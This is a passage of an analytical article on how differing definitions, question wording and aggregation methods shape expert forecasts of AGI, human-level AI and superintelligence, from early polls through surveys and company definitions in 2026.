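The two men also disagreed about progress. Kurzweil thought that pessimists were extrapolating linearly even though information technology improves exponentially. Brooks thought that a laboratory demonstration takes about thirty years to become a practical product, and he saw no evidence that his own generation was living at the critical time. But Ford didn't ask Brooks when a machine would pass a Turing test, or Kurzweil when a robot would be able to assemble furniture, so nobody can say how much of the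 171-year gap between their forecasts comes from their beliefs about progress and how much from their definitions. The anonymous guesses are even harder to interpret, because readers can't match them with what each guest said about AGI.

In Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Ford concluded, "This is an unsettled field. It's not like physics." Errors tend to cancel out when physicists average repeated measurements of the same quantity, but averaging dates for different events doesn't have this benefit. Press coverage mostly ignored the problem, and an article at skimmth.is took the 2099 average to mean that AGI was "a comfortable distance away".

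### Kurzweil's 2029 and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil told Ford that in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he dated to 1989, he had given a range of about ten years either side of 2029. He settled on 2029 itself in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and had kept that date since. He regarded AGI and human-level AI as synonyms but disliked the term AGI because he heard it as a criticism of the rest of AI.

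He predicted "a human level of intelligence" for 2029, as judged by the Turing test. He believed that language requires the full range of human intelligence, so a machine that could converse as well as a person would have the rest too. In 2018 he thought chatbots still failed mainly because they didn't follow up the implications of what people told them. If a parent mentions a daughter at nursery school, for example, a chatbot shouldn't ask three turns later whether the parent has children.

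Kurzweil also has a formal bet on this prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil maintains that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor believes none will. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000.

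A committee is responsible for the detailed procedure. According to the rules quoted in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each session has at least three trials, in each of which the judges hold interviews and then vote. Three judges each spend two hours in typed conversation with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the people.

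The test in the bet is much harder than the short chats behind some earlier claims. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a version of the Turing test, but not the one in the bet. According to *Press and Appearances*, Kurzweil found the program lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

The bet's test is still narrower than most definitions of AGI. A machine could win it for Kurzweil without being able to handle a tool or do any particular job, and it could cost any amount to run. Müller and Bostrom expected HLMI to pass the Turing test but did not claim that any machine that passed would be HLMI. By September 2025, the forecast for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test in time. Someone could agree with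 that figure and also share Brooks's guess of 2200 for AGI.

### Four meanings of superintelligence

Authors and pollsters disagreed about how far beyond human-level AI a system had to be, and at what, to count as "superintelligence."

| Source | How much better | Better than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | Greatly | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | Greatly | Every human | Most professions |
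| Etzioni's poll, 2016 | Much smarter | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Ford's glossary, 2018 | By any margin | Any human being | General intellectual capability |

A machine could far outperform every lawyer, driver, builder and accountant, and people in most other jobs, but have no talent for science or friendship. It would meet the condition in Müller and Bostrom's poll. It would fail Etzioni's, which lists "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the fields the machine must master, and probably Bostrom's too. A brilliant system that could not act on the physical world could satisfy Bostrom's definition, which concerns cognitive performance, but might fail the poll's test if enough professions require physical work.

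Müller and Bostrom report in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. A reader could easily miss that this result is for the poll's looser definition of superintelligence, because they quote the stricter one from Bostrom's book in their introduction. The respondents also disagreed widely, with people from the AGI conferences giving a median chance of 90% that superintelligence would follow within thirty years and the most-cited AI authors giving 50%.

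Etzioni took his definition almost word for word from Bostrom's 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* Hinton and Brooks were among those who answered his poll. Etzioni titled his article "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", but in the poll question he asked only about timing.

Writers have since cited the poll alongside forecasts of human-level AI. Walsh is wary of the comparison, but notes that the poll's results look similar to Müller and Bostrom's if one equates Etzioni's question with theirs about a 90% chance of HLMI. There is little reason to equate them, because Etzioni asked when people expected superintelligence, meaning machines that outthink the best scientists rather than machines that can do most jobs, and he didn't mention a probability.

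Ford's definition of superintelligence sets the lowest bar, because a machine needs only to exceed the general ability of any human, even slightly. By that definition, Kurzweil's date for superintelligence is also 2029, since he expected machines to become superhuman as soon as they reached human level. He pointed out that they could already search 100,000 books in half a second and lagged behind only in understanding. His better-known date of 2045 is for what he calls the singularity. He predicted that by then people will have connected their brains to computers in the cloud and multiplied their intelligence a billion times. Ford asked whether the singularity meant an intelligence explosion or the arrival of true superintelligence, and Kurzweil answered that he expected exponential growth without an explosion.

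### How 2040 lost its definition

The 2040 date shows how a definition can get lost when writers repeat a result. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", deliberately avoiding both "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence". In 2015 the blog *Wait But Why* described their poll to a large audience. In the passage that Ogilvy reprints, the blog uses both of the rejected terms, saying that the poll asked about "Human Level Machine Intelligence" and that the median participant thinks "we'll have AGI 25 years from now". The passage does not mention "most human professions", which was part of the poll's definition.

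By 2018 the date had become part of a range. Ford wrote that most other surveys cluster between 2040 and 2050 "for human-level AI" and referred readers to AI Impacts' list of surveys. That list includes Müller and Bostrom's poll, the 2009 conference survey that dated the Turing test to 2040, and the 2011 one that did not define its milestone. Two large surveys of AI researchers, by Grace's team and by Walsh, were already out, and both gave 2061, which is outside Ford's range.

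A year later, Mind Matters (2019) repeated an account of Ford's book from a review in the technology magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It said that larger surveys "have suggested 2040–2050" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Over three retellings, a forecast about most professions had become a general expert view about AGI, and readers could not tell from the sentence that it had changed.

Kurzweil told Ford that expert opinion had been moving towards his own view, from hundreds of years at a Stanford conference around 1999, to about 50 years at the Dartmouth anniversary meeting of 2006, to 20 or 30 years in 2018. He was at the Dartmouth meeting but may have misremembered what its poll asked. When participants voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 82% chose "more than 50 years" or "never". The figure of 50 years fits a different question from the same day,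 which asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. There, 44 of 89 voters chose 50 years or less. If Kurzweil was thinking of that vote, his 2006 figure was a forecast about neuroscience, and the trend he described is partly due to a change in the question.

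## How far wording alone moves a forecast

Grace's team has tested the effect of wording directly with experiments in its own survey series, now called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In each round, the team randomly gives respondents different versions of some questions. If two large groups then give very different dates, the difference comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

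### Every task or every occupation

Most respondents who forecast when machines would reach human-level performance saw the question about HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group saw a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation counted if "machines could be built to carry out the task", whether or not anyone had built them. In 2023 both groups also read the same instructions to ignore work where being human is an intrinsic advantage and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

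| Round | 50% year, every task (HLMI) | 50% year, every occupation (FAOL) | Gap | Gap between the 10% years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 10 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | no figure |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. In the 2016 round, the dates were 45 and 122 years away. The fourth round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, and its dates here come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

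Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising because the two events are so similar. An occupation consists of tasks, and the FAOL definition uses the word "task" for the work of an occupation. If machines can do everything an accountant does better and more cheaply than the accountant, they can do the accountant's job. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But respondents put FAOL two or three generations later. Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts", and according to Portfolio.hu they still found the cause unclear in the 2024 round.

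A job also requires somebody to coordinate its tasks and take responsibility for the result. Coordinating is itself something workers do, so "every task" ought to include it, but respondents may not have read the phrase so literally. They may have pictured a long list of separate, well-defined exercises, like the ones researchers use to test AI systems.

In the table, the two questions look much closer at the 10% years, partly because of averaging. Among the 2023 respondents who named years, the median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years for HLMI and 40 years for FAOL, according to tables in Adamczewski's reanalysis. The published curve averages everyone's probabilities, so a minority who expect full automation soon can bring the average to 10% early on. Adamczewski also found that respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The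 50% date of 2116 comes from averaging these two groups, and few respondents would give it as their own.

### Possible reasons for the gap

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the whole gap is a framing effect, a difference caused only by the wording of the question. An oddity in the 2016 results supports this. Respondents also estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, including their own job of AI researcher. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date for automating that job was 80 years away for respondents who took their first degree in Europe, 109 years for Asia and 124 years for North America. The date for HLMI was 45 years away for all respondents combined, and 30 years for those from Asia, even though a machine must be able to do AI research to count as HLMI.

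The same Asian group dated the automation of all occupations about five years before that of AI researchers, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation. Only 97 people from all regions answered the FAOL question in 2016, so this inconsistency may be noise. The difference between 45 years and 80 or more is harder to dismiss. But naming a job doesn't always produce a late date. Respondents in 2016 put the automation of truck drivers 10 to 13 years away and that of retail salespeople 10 to 20 years away.

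After testing questions on researchers, Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Physical work such as plumbing does seem further from automation than drafting letters, but the answers about particular jobs don't fit this explanation well. In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to do surgeons' work in 31 to 46 years, depending on their region, far sooner than the work of AI researchers, which is mostly done at a desk.

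The 2023 respondents who answered the FAOL question also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical work received the most answers, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, then healthcare, management, and the arts and media. None of these five categories is a manual trade, though healthcare involves plenty of physical skill. The respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have made them think of computer work, and people may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. Even so, if manual labour were the main reason for the late FAOL date, more respondents would likely have named builders or electricians. Physical work probably explains only a small part of the gap.

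Respondents may also have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the FAOL estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, and some respondents probably read the question the same way. But if most had, they should have given late dates for truck drivers and shop workers too, since employers would also need time to replace them. Machines would also have to take about seventy years to come into general use after becoming better and cheaper than workers, which would be an extraordinarily long delay.

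The order of the questions may better explain why FAOL forecasts were later than HLMI forecasts. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation likely to be among the last and estimated a date for it too. Someone who has just written "judge, 2110" can't consistently say that machines will be able to do all jobs by 2050. The HLMI question didn't follow such questions, so respondents could answer it without considering which task would be hardest to automate.

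The evidence that thinking about jobs first leads to later forecasts is mixed. Walsh's experts judged the automation risk of seventy occupations before they forecast HLMI, and their median of 2061 was the same as the combined HLMI date from the 2016 ESPAI, whose respondents did not do this exercise. Thinking about jobs in general therefore doesn't seem to add decades. But Walsh asked about "most" professions and didn't ask anyone to name the last job to be automated. Researchers could settle this in ESPAI by asking half of the FAOL group the question about all occupations first.

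Finally, only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics or a collapse in research funding. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 55% on average, while those asked about FAOL gave only 25% within 50 years. If possible disruption were the only reason for the difference, a rough calculation implies that respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a disaster will hold up automation for the next half-century. A few may believe that, but it seems unlikely that most had it in mind when answering a question that doesn't mention disasters.

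Question order and a framing effect together seem the most likely explanation, with some misreading of feasibility as adoption. ESPAI can't separate these causes because the two groups differed in the noun, the preceding questions and the stated assumption. The 69-year gap in 2023 is the combined effect of all three differences, and the words "task" and "occupation" may account for only part of it.

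### Asking for years or for probabilities

ESPAI contains a cleaner experiment, in which the event and its definition stay the same. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to a "fixed-probabilities" format and half to a "fixed-years" format, and each person kept the same format for the whole survey. The first group saw three probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the event to become that likely, while the second saw three periods and estimated a probability for each. The median answers about HLMI in 2023, from Adamczewski's tables, were as follows.

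| Fixed probabilities: respondents saw | They answered | Fixed years: respondents saw | They answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The two halves of the middle row should match. People who supplied years thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, but people who were given "20 years" thought the chance was only 30%. They reached 50% at 40 years. (For the other milestones the longest period was 50 years. The team used 40 for HLMI by mistake in an earlier round and kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

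Fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves gives a 50% date 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away in the fixed-years group. The published HLMI date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, comes from weighting the two groups equally, so it combines two quite different forecasts, about 2040 and about 2057.

A consistent forecaster would describe the same probability curve whether asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. Grace and colleagues had already found in 2016 that respondents' answers differed between the two formats on every question about dates. They knew of no good evidence on which format gives more accurate forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson could be automated by 2043. Only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities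 group gave a later year for a 50% chance.

Sarma and colleagues write that the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The difference in 2023 was slightly larger, at 17 years. It affects comparisons with older surveys that asked only for years, because that format produces earlier dates.

Question format and the choice between tasks and occupations can also reinforce each other, giving readers very different impressions of what AI researchers expect. In October 2023, one randomly chosen group of AI researchers gave a median estimate of 20 years until there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group from the same population, surveyed the same month, gave a median probability of 10% that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within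 50 years.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Someone who has spent five years in speech recognition and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance would, at a constant pace, expect the rest to take another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The calculation ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time, whereas "every task" includes those in the slowest area. Still, it suggests that the HLMI date is closer than the FAOL date to what researchers would infer from their own experience.

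### How analysts' choices change the date

The forecast date also depends on how an analyst combines respondents' answers. Suppose Ana gives an event a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2050, while Ben gives it a 5% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2130. The average of their 50% years is 2080. An analyst who averages their probabilities instead, as the ESPAI team does, would report a 50% chance by 2050, thirty years earlier.

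With only two forecasters there is no middle opinion, so a median needs a third. Carla gives 20% by 2050, 36% by 2080 and 50% by 2100. Ana gives 99% by 2080 and Ben 15%, so the mean of the three forecasts for that year is 50%. Carla's probability is always between the other two, so it is the median, and it doesn't reach 50% until 2100. Lowering Ana's 99% to 60% would reduce the mean but leave the median unchanged.

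Averaging the years hardly works for ESPAI, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. A handful of such answers is probably why the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL, among people who named years, was about 784,000 years. Müller and Bostrom's results are less extreme, but the choice between median and mean still determines which group looks more optimistic. The median year for HLMI was 2040 among people from the AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited authors, while the means were 2073 and 2072.

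Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and made two changes that affect the headline date. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight, and he took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also fitted more flexible curves to individual answers, but this made little difference. The resulting 50% date was 2073, 26 years later than the published date for HLMI and 43 years earlier than the one for FAOL.

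Nearly all of the 26-year difference comes from pooling the two questions. When Adamczewski kept them apart, his median method gave 50% years very similar to the published ones. Using the median mainly makes the forecast look more certain. His pooled curve rises from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103, a span of 55 years, while the published curve for HLMI alone takes 79 years to rise from 20% to 80%.

Adamczewski defends pooling by arguing that the two questions are versions of the same one. He notes that ESPAI's authors already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although the format has a large effect there too. His argument is good if the task and occupation questions describe the same event. If respondents had different events in mind, the pooled date of 2073 applies to neither, and it also reflects any effect the lead-in questions had on the FAOL answers. Adamczewski is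 only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

Adamczewski had a practical reason for wanting a single figure, which was that most people who cite the survey by Grace and colleagues repeat only the earlier date, for HLMI, although the abstract gives both. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper. Seven of them gave a date for human-level performance. Six reported HLMI alone, one reported both, and none reported FAOL alone.

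Six articles is a small sample, and their writers weren't necessarily choosing the date that suited them. They may have cited the HLMI date because more than twice as many respondents answered that question and because it resembles the questions in earlier surveys. Either way, readers learn that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by about the middle of the century, but not that another random group from the same survey expected something very similar only in the next century.

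The table below gives the size of each effect in years, for checking claims that a forecast has moved. The effects matter when two forecasts differ in wording or method. They largely cancel out when a survey repeats the same questions and calculation, so the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 can be real even though it is smaller than the effect of the answer format.

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the 50% date |
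|---|---|---|
| "Every occupation" replaces "every task", with different lead-in questions and no assumption about disruption | The population of researchers | 77 years later in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023, 56 in 2024 |
| Respondents give probabilities for set years, not years for set probabilities | The population and the event (HLMI, 2023) | 17 years later |
| Analysts extrapolate from past progress in each area, and don't ask for a date | The population (compared with HLMI, 2023) | 5 years earlier |
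| An analyst adds the FAOL answers to the HLMI answers and takes medians | The survey (2023) | 26 years later than HLMI alone |
| An analyst reports the mean year, not the median | The individual answers (Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13) | 41 years later |

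## What forecasts made since 2020 ask about

ESPAI has kept the same definition of HLMI since 2016, so readers can compare its rounds. Most other forecasters in the 2020s have written new definitions. Some predict when an economic upheaval will happen or when a single kind of job will be automated, and one expert panel predicts the date of a vote among its own members.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that the milestone to watch is AI's effect on society, regardless of the AI's form or how it works. He used the term transformative AI for a system that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In the passage that *agi (disambiguation)* quotes, he allowed that such a system may lack many human abilities.

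This definition doesn't measure AI against human abilities. A system that was very good at designing drugs, materials and machinery might qualify even if it couldn't teach a class or cook a meal, while a machine that could do everything a person can might not qualify because it cost too much to run or governments kept it out of use. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before or after HLMI. Deciding whether it had arrived would also take time, since economic historians still disagree about when the industrial revolution began.

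In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when someone could afford it. She estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. A year earlier, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had used the same term for AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" may refer to different events.

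### Automating the work of AI companies

Cotra has since proposed narrower milestones on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She considers how output in a sector of the economy would change if every human were removed. In farming it would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters need human operators. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner hinders a strong program.

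Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely manage it, so the date might pass unnoticed. She expects parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She expects the same three milestones later in AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, because production requires robots and many physical skills.

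She warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. For example, she roughly estimates two years to adequacy, four to parity and five to supremacy. A journalist could describe any of these milestones as the automation of AI research.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts something similar to parity in one occupation, programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the automated coder has arrived once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The programmers might still be better than the AI at some important parts of the job. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The AI they forecast doesn't have to be able to practise law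 or lay bricks, or even choose which experiments an AI company should run.

With a milestone this narrow, forecasters can calculate a date from a few estimates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, which is 1 above no uplift at all. He expected that excess to double every five months, and thought an uplift of about 20 would correspond to the automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

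log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. In the group's fuller model, the threshold is 32 in the median case, which would add less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters more. A survey of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave an average uplift of 4, while a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, found between 1.04 and 1.2 (METR thought its figures were too low). In the same formula, the wait is 13 months if today's uplift is 4 and 33 months if it is 1.2.

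For all the forecasts in its August update, the group assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention, for example, to slow it down. The group concedes that it had not been clear about this before, so the April dates may or may not allow for such delays.

By November the group was focusing on a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their biggest reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Someone who compares only the dates, mid-2028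 in April and 2027 in November, will underestimate how much the group's views have changed, because the November milestone covers AI research, which involves more than writing software.

Evidence from inside AI companies gives some reason for doubt. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. An agent that fails at more than half of these short tasks is far from replacing the world's best researchers. But the agents were improving rapidly.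 In March, seven months earlier, they had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

A milestone in software engineering also needs a success rate. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, predicts that at the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% chance of completing fairly difficult software projects that would take people years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that the limit will be more like hours or days.

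The AI Futures Project uses a third milestone when it labels a date "AGI", top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. That is a lower standard, because most white-collar workers aren't top experts and AI could automate their jobs without matching top experts.

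### LEAP's AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in two parts, and a commercially available AI system must satisfy both.

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with how well professionals performed in 2025.
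- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The system can fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation but not at a whole occupation, so the date depends on whichever desk job is hardest to automate. A footnote in the same article gives a different wording, which requires a commercial system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating nine professionals in ten, but a system could fail at every task in some occupations and still meet this definition.

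The panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it did. They didn't directly forecast when the system would exist. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, had medians of 80% and 2047.

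The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century. Multiplying the experts' other answers by 80% gives a rough overall forecast.

| By | Probability if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065 and so corresponds to about 2057. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, and the person who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other. Still, 2057 is a better figure than 2050 to compare with ESPAI's dates, because those come from curves that include respondents who thought HLMI might never arrive. For superforecasters, the same calculation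 gives a 40% chance by 2047.

The effect of the panel vote is harder to estimate. It could make the date later, because panellists may want to see the system at work in many occupations before they agree, and evidence from some professions would take years to collect. It could also make the date earlier, because no panellist can check every desk job, and a majority might be persuaded by impressive performance in law, medicine and programming while the system still failed at less familiar work. Some panellists might also vote according to their own idea of AGI. Delay seems more likely overall, since the system must already be on sale and more than half of a varied group must find its abilities convincing. Comparing these answers with those of panellists who forecast the capability itself would show the size of the effect.

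In the same survey, the experts also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, a much narrower milestone from METR's tests. Their median year was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The same panel thus gave dates about two decades apart for two milestones that a journalist might describe as AI doing a professional's work.

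### Definitions written by companies

OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to METR's *AGI*, this definition dates from the company's 2018 charter. Like Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, it requires only "most" work and sets no limit on cost. Unlike theirs, it explicitly requires autonomy and weights work by economic value rather than counting professions. If desk work accounts for most of the value, software alone could meet the definition. The definition does not specify which humans the systems must outperform, and Sarma and colleagues adopt a slightly easier version in which matching humans is enough.

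Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also described AGI as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". *agi (disambiguation)* calls this description particularly weak. "Many" could mean twenty fields out of thousands, so the description hardly identifies an event that a forecaster could put a date on.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft needed a more exact definition. *agi (disambiguation)* cites a report in The Information that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as reached when OpenAI developed systems that could make $100 billion in profits, slightly more than Apple was making at the time. This threshold doesn't directly measure ability. OpenAI could reach it with a very popular product that falls well short of AGI in other senses, and might never reach it with a far more capable system if competition kept prices low. Since April 2026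 the contract has used fixed dates, which make any such definition unnecessary.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds the term AGI too religious and too close to science fiction, and prefers "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could work independently for days or weeks, using the same computer tools as a remote employee. It would not need a body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei also imagines millions of copies working at many times human speed. A Nobel laureate is a much higher standard than a typical professional, but the definition depends heavily on which fields count as "relevant".

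In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but calls the prediction too imprecise. It proposes a more exact version and puts the chance of meeting it by early 2027 at around 6%. A sceptic who used an easier version would have given a higher figure without being more optimistic about AI.

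### Levels and test scores

Some researchers have proposed ways to measure progress towards AGI without a single threshold based on jobs. The "Levels of AGI" scheme, which a Google DeepMind team first published in 2023, ranks general systems by how they compare with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The team thought most existing ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level, and didn't require a system to be autonomous or affect the real world.

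If Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" means a typical member of the profession, it is close to Competent on this scale. LEAP has the same comparator as the Expert level, and TED-AI would probably be Virtuoso or higher. The ranking covers only skill, so it leaves out LEAP's other requirements.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses psychology instead. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, each worth 10% of the total score. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57%.

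The total score is a poor basis for forecasting when AI will do most work. GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it could do 57% of jobs. Both models scored especially badly on storing new long-term memories, and a worker who never remembered yesterday's decisions would struggle in almost any profession. Yet because all the abilities are weighted equally, a system with perfect scores in everything else could reach 90% without this one. The separate scores do show which abilities a system lacks.

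The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. His ARC-AGI tests use visual puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and unfamiliar to the machine. He is uninterested in the automation of ordinary tasks, which he thinks a system can achieve by memorising. Someone who accepts his definition could agree with every date for the automated coder without expecting AGI to arrive then.

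### "Superintelligence" in 2026

Superintelligence is now a political term as well as a research one. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what the Associated Press described as a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". Its measures include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these obviously depends on a system reaching a particular level of ability, so the term here seems to mean advanced AI generally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, describes it simply as an accord on AI safety.

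The United States used the word again that month, when it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If both names refer to the same talks, "superintelligence" can't mean anything much more specific here than AI.

Forecasters use "superintelligence" more precisely, though not consistently. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that people who discuss timelines now typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence, usually AI that can do approximately everything better than "you". He applies the word both to AI that can fully automate AI research and to TED-AI, which only has to equal the best human experts. The AI Futures Project gives separate dates for TED-AI and artificial superintelligence, so it could treat a system that Zvi calls superintelligent as a step towards superintelligence.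 Neither of the systems Zvi describes necessarily meets Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance. An AI that automates AI research might be useless at law or diplomacy, and TED-AI might do no better than the best human experts.

Campaigners have proposed a legal definition of artificial superintelligence. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines it as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system might meet this definition through its abilities in biology and military strategy alone, even if it did not outperform people in most professions. Because nobody could safely test for superintelligence, developers who exceed the treaty's limits without permission are presumed to be trying to build it.

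### How the newer definitions compare with the older ones

The table sets these milestones beside the two main definitions of HLMI. "Not stated" means that the usual wording leaves the point open.

| Milestone | Share of work | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work | One system or many | Where it must exist, and who judges | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
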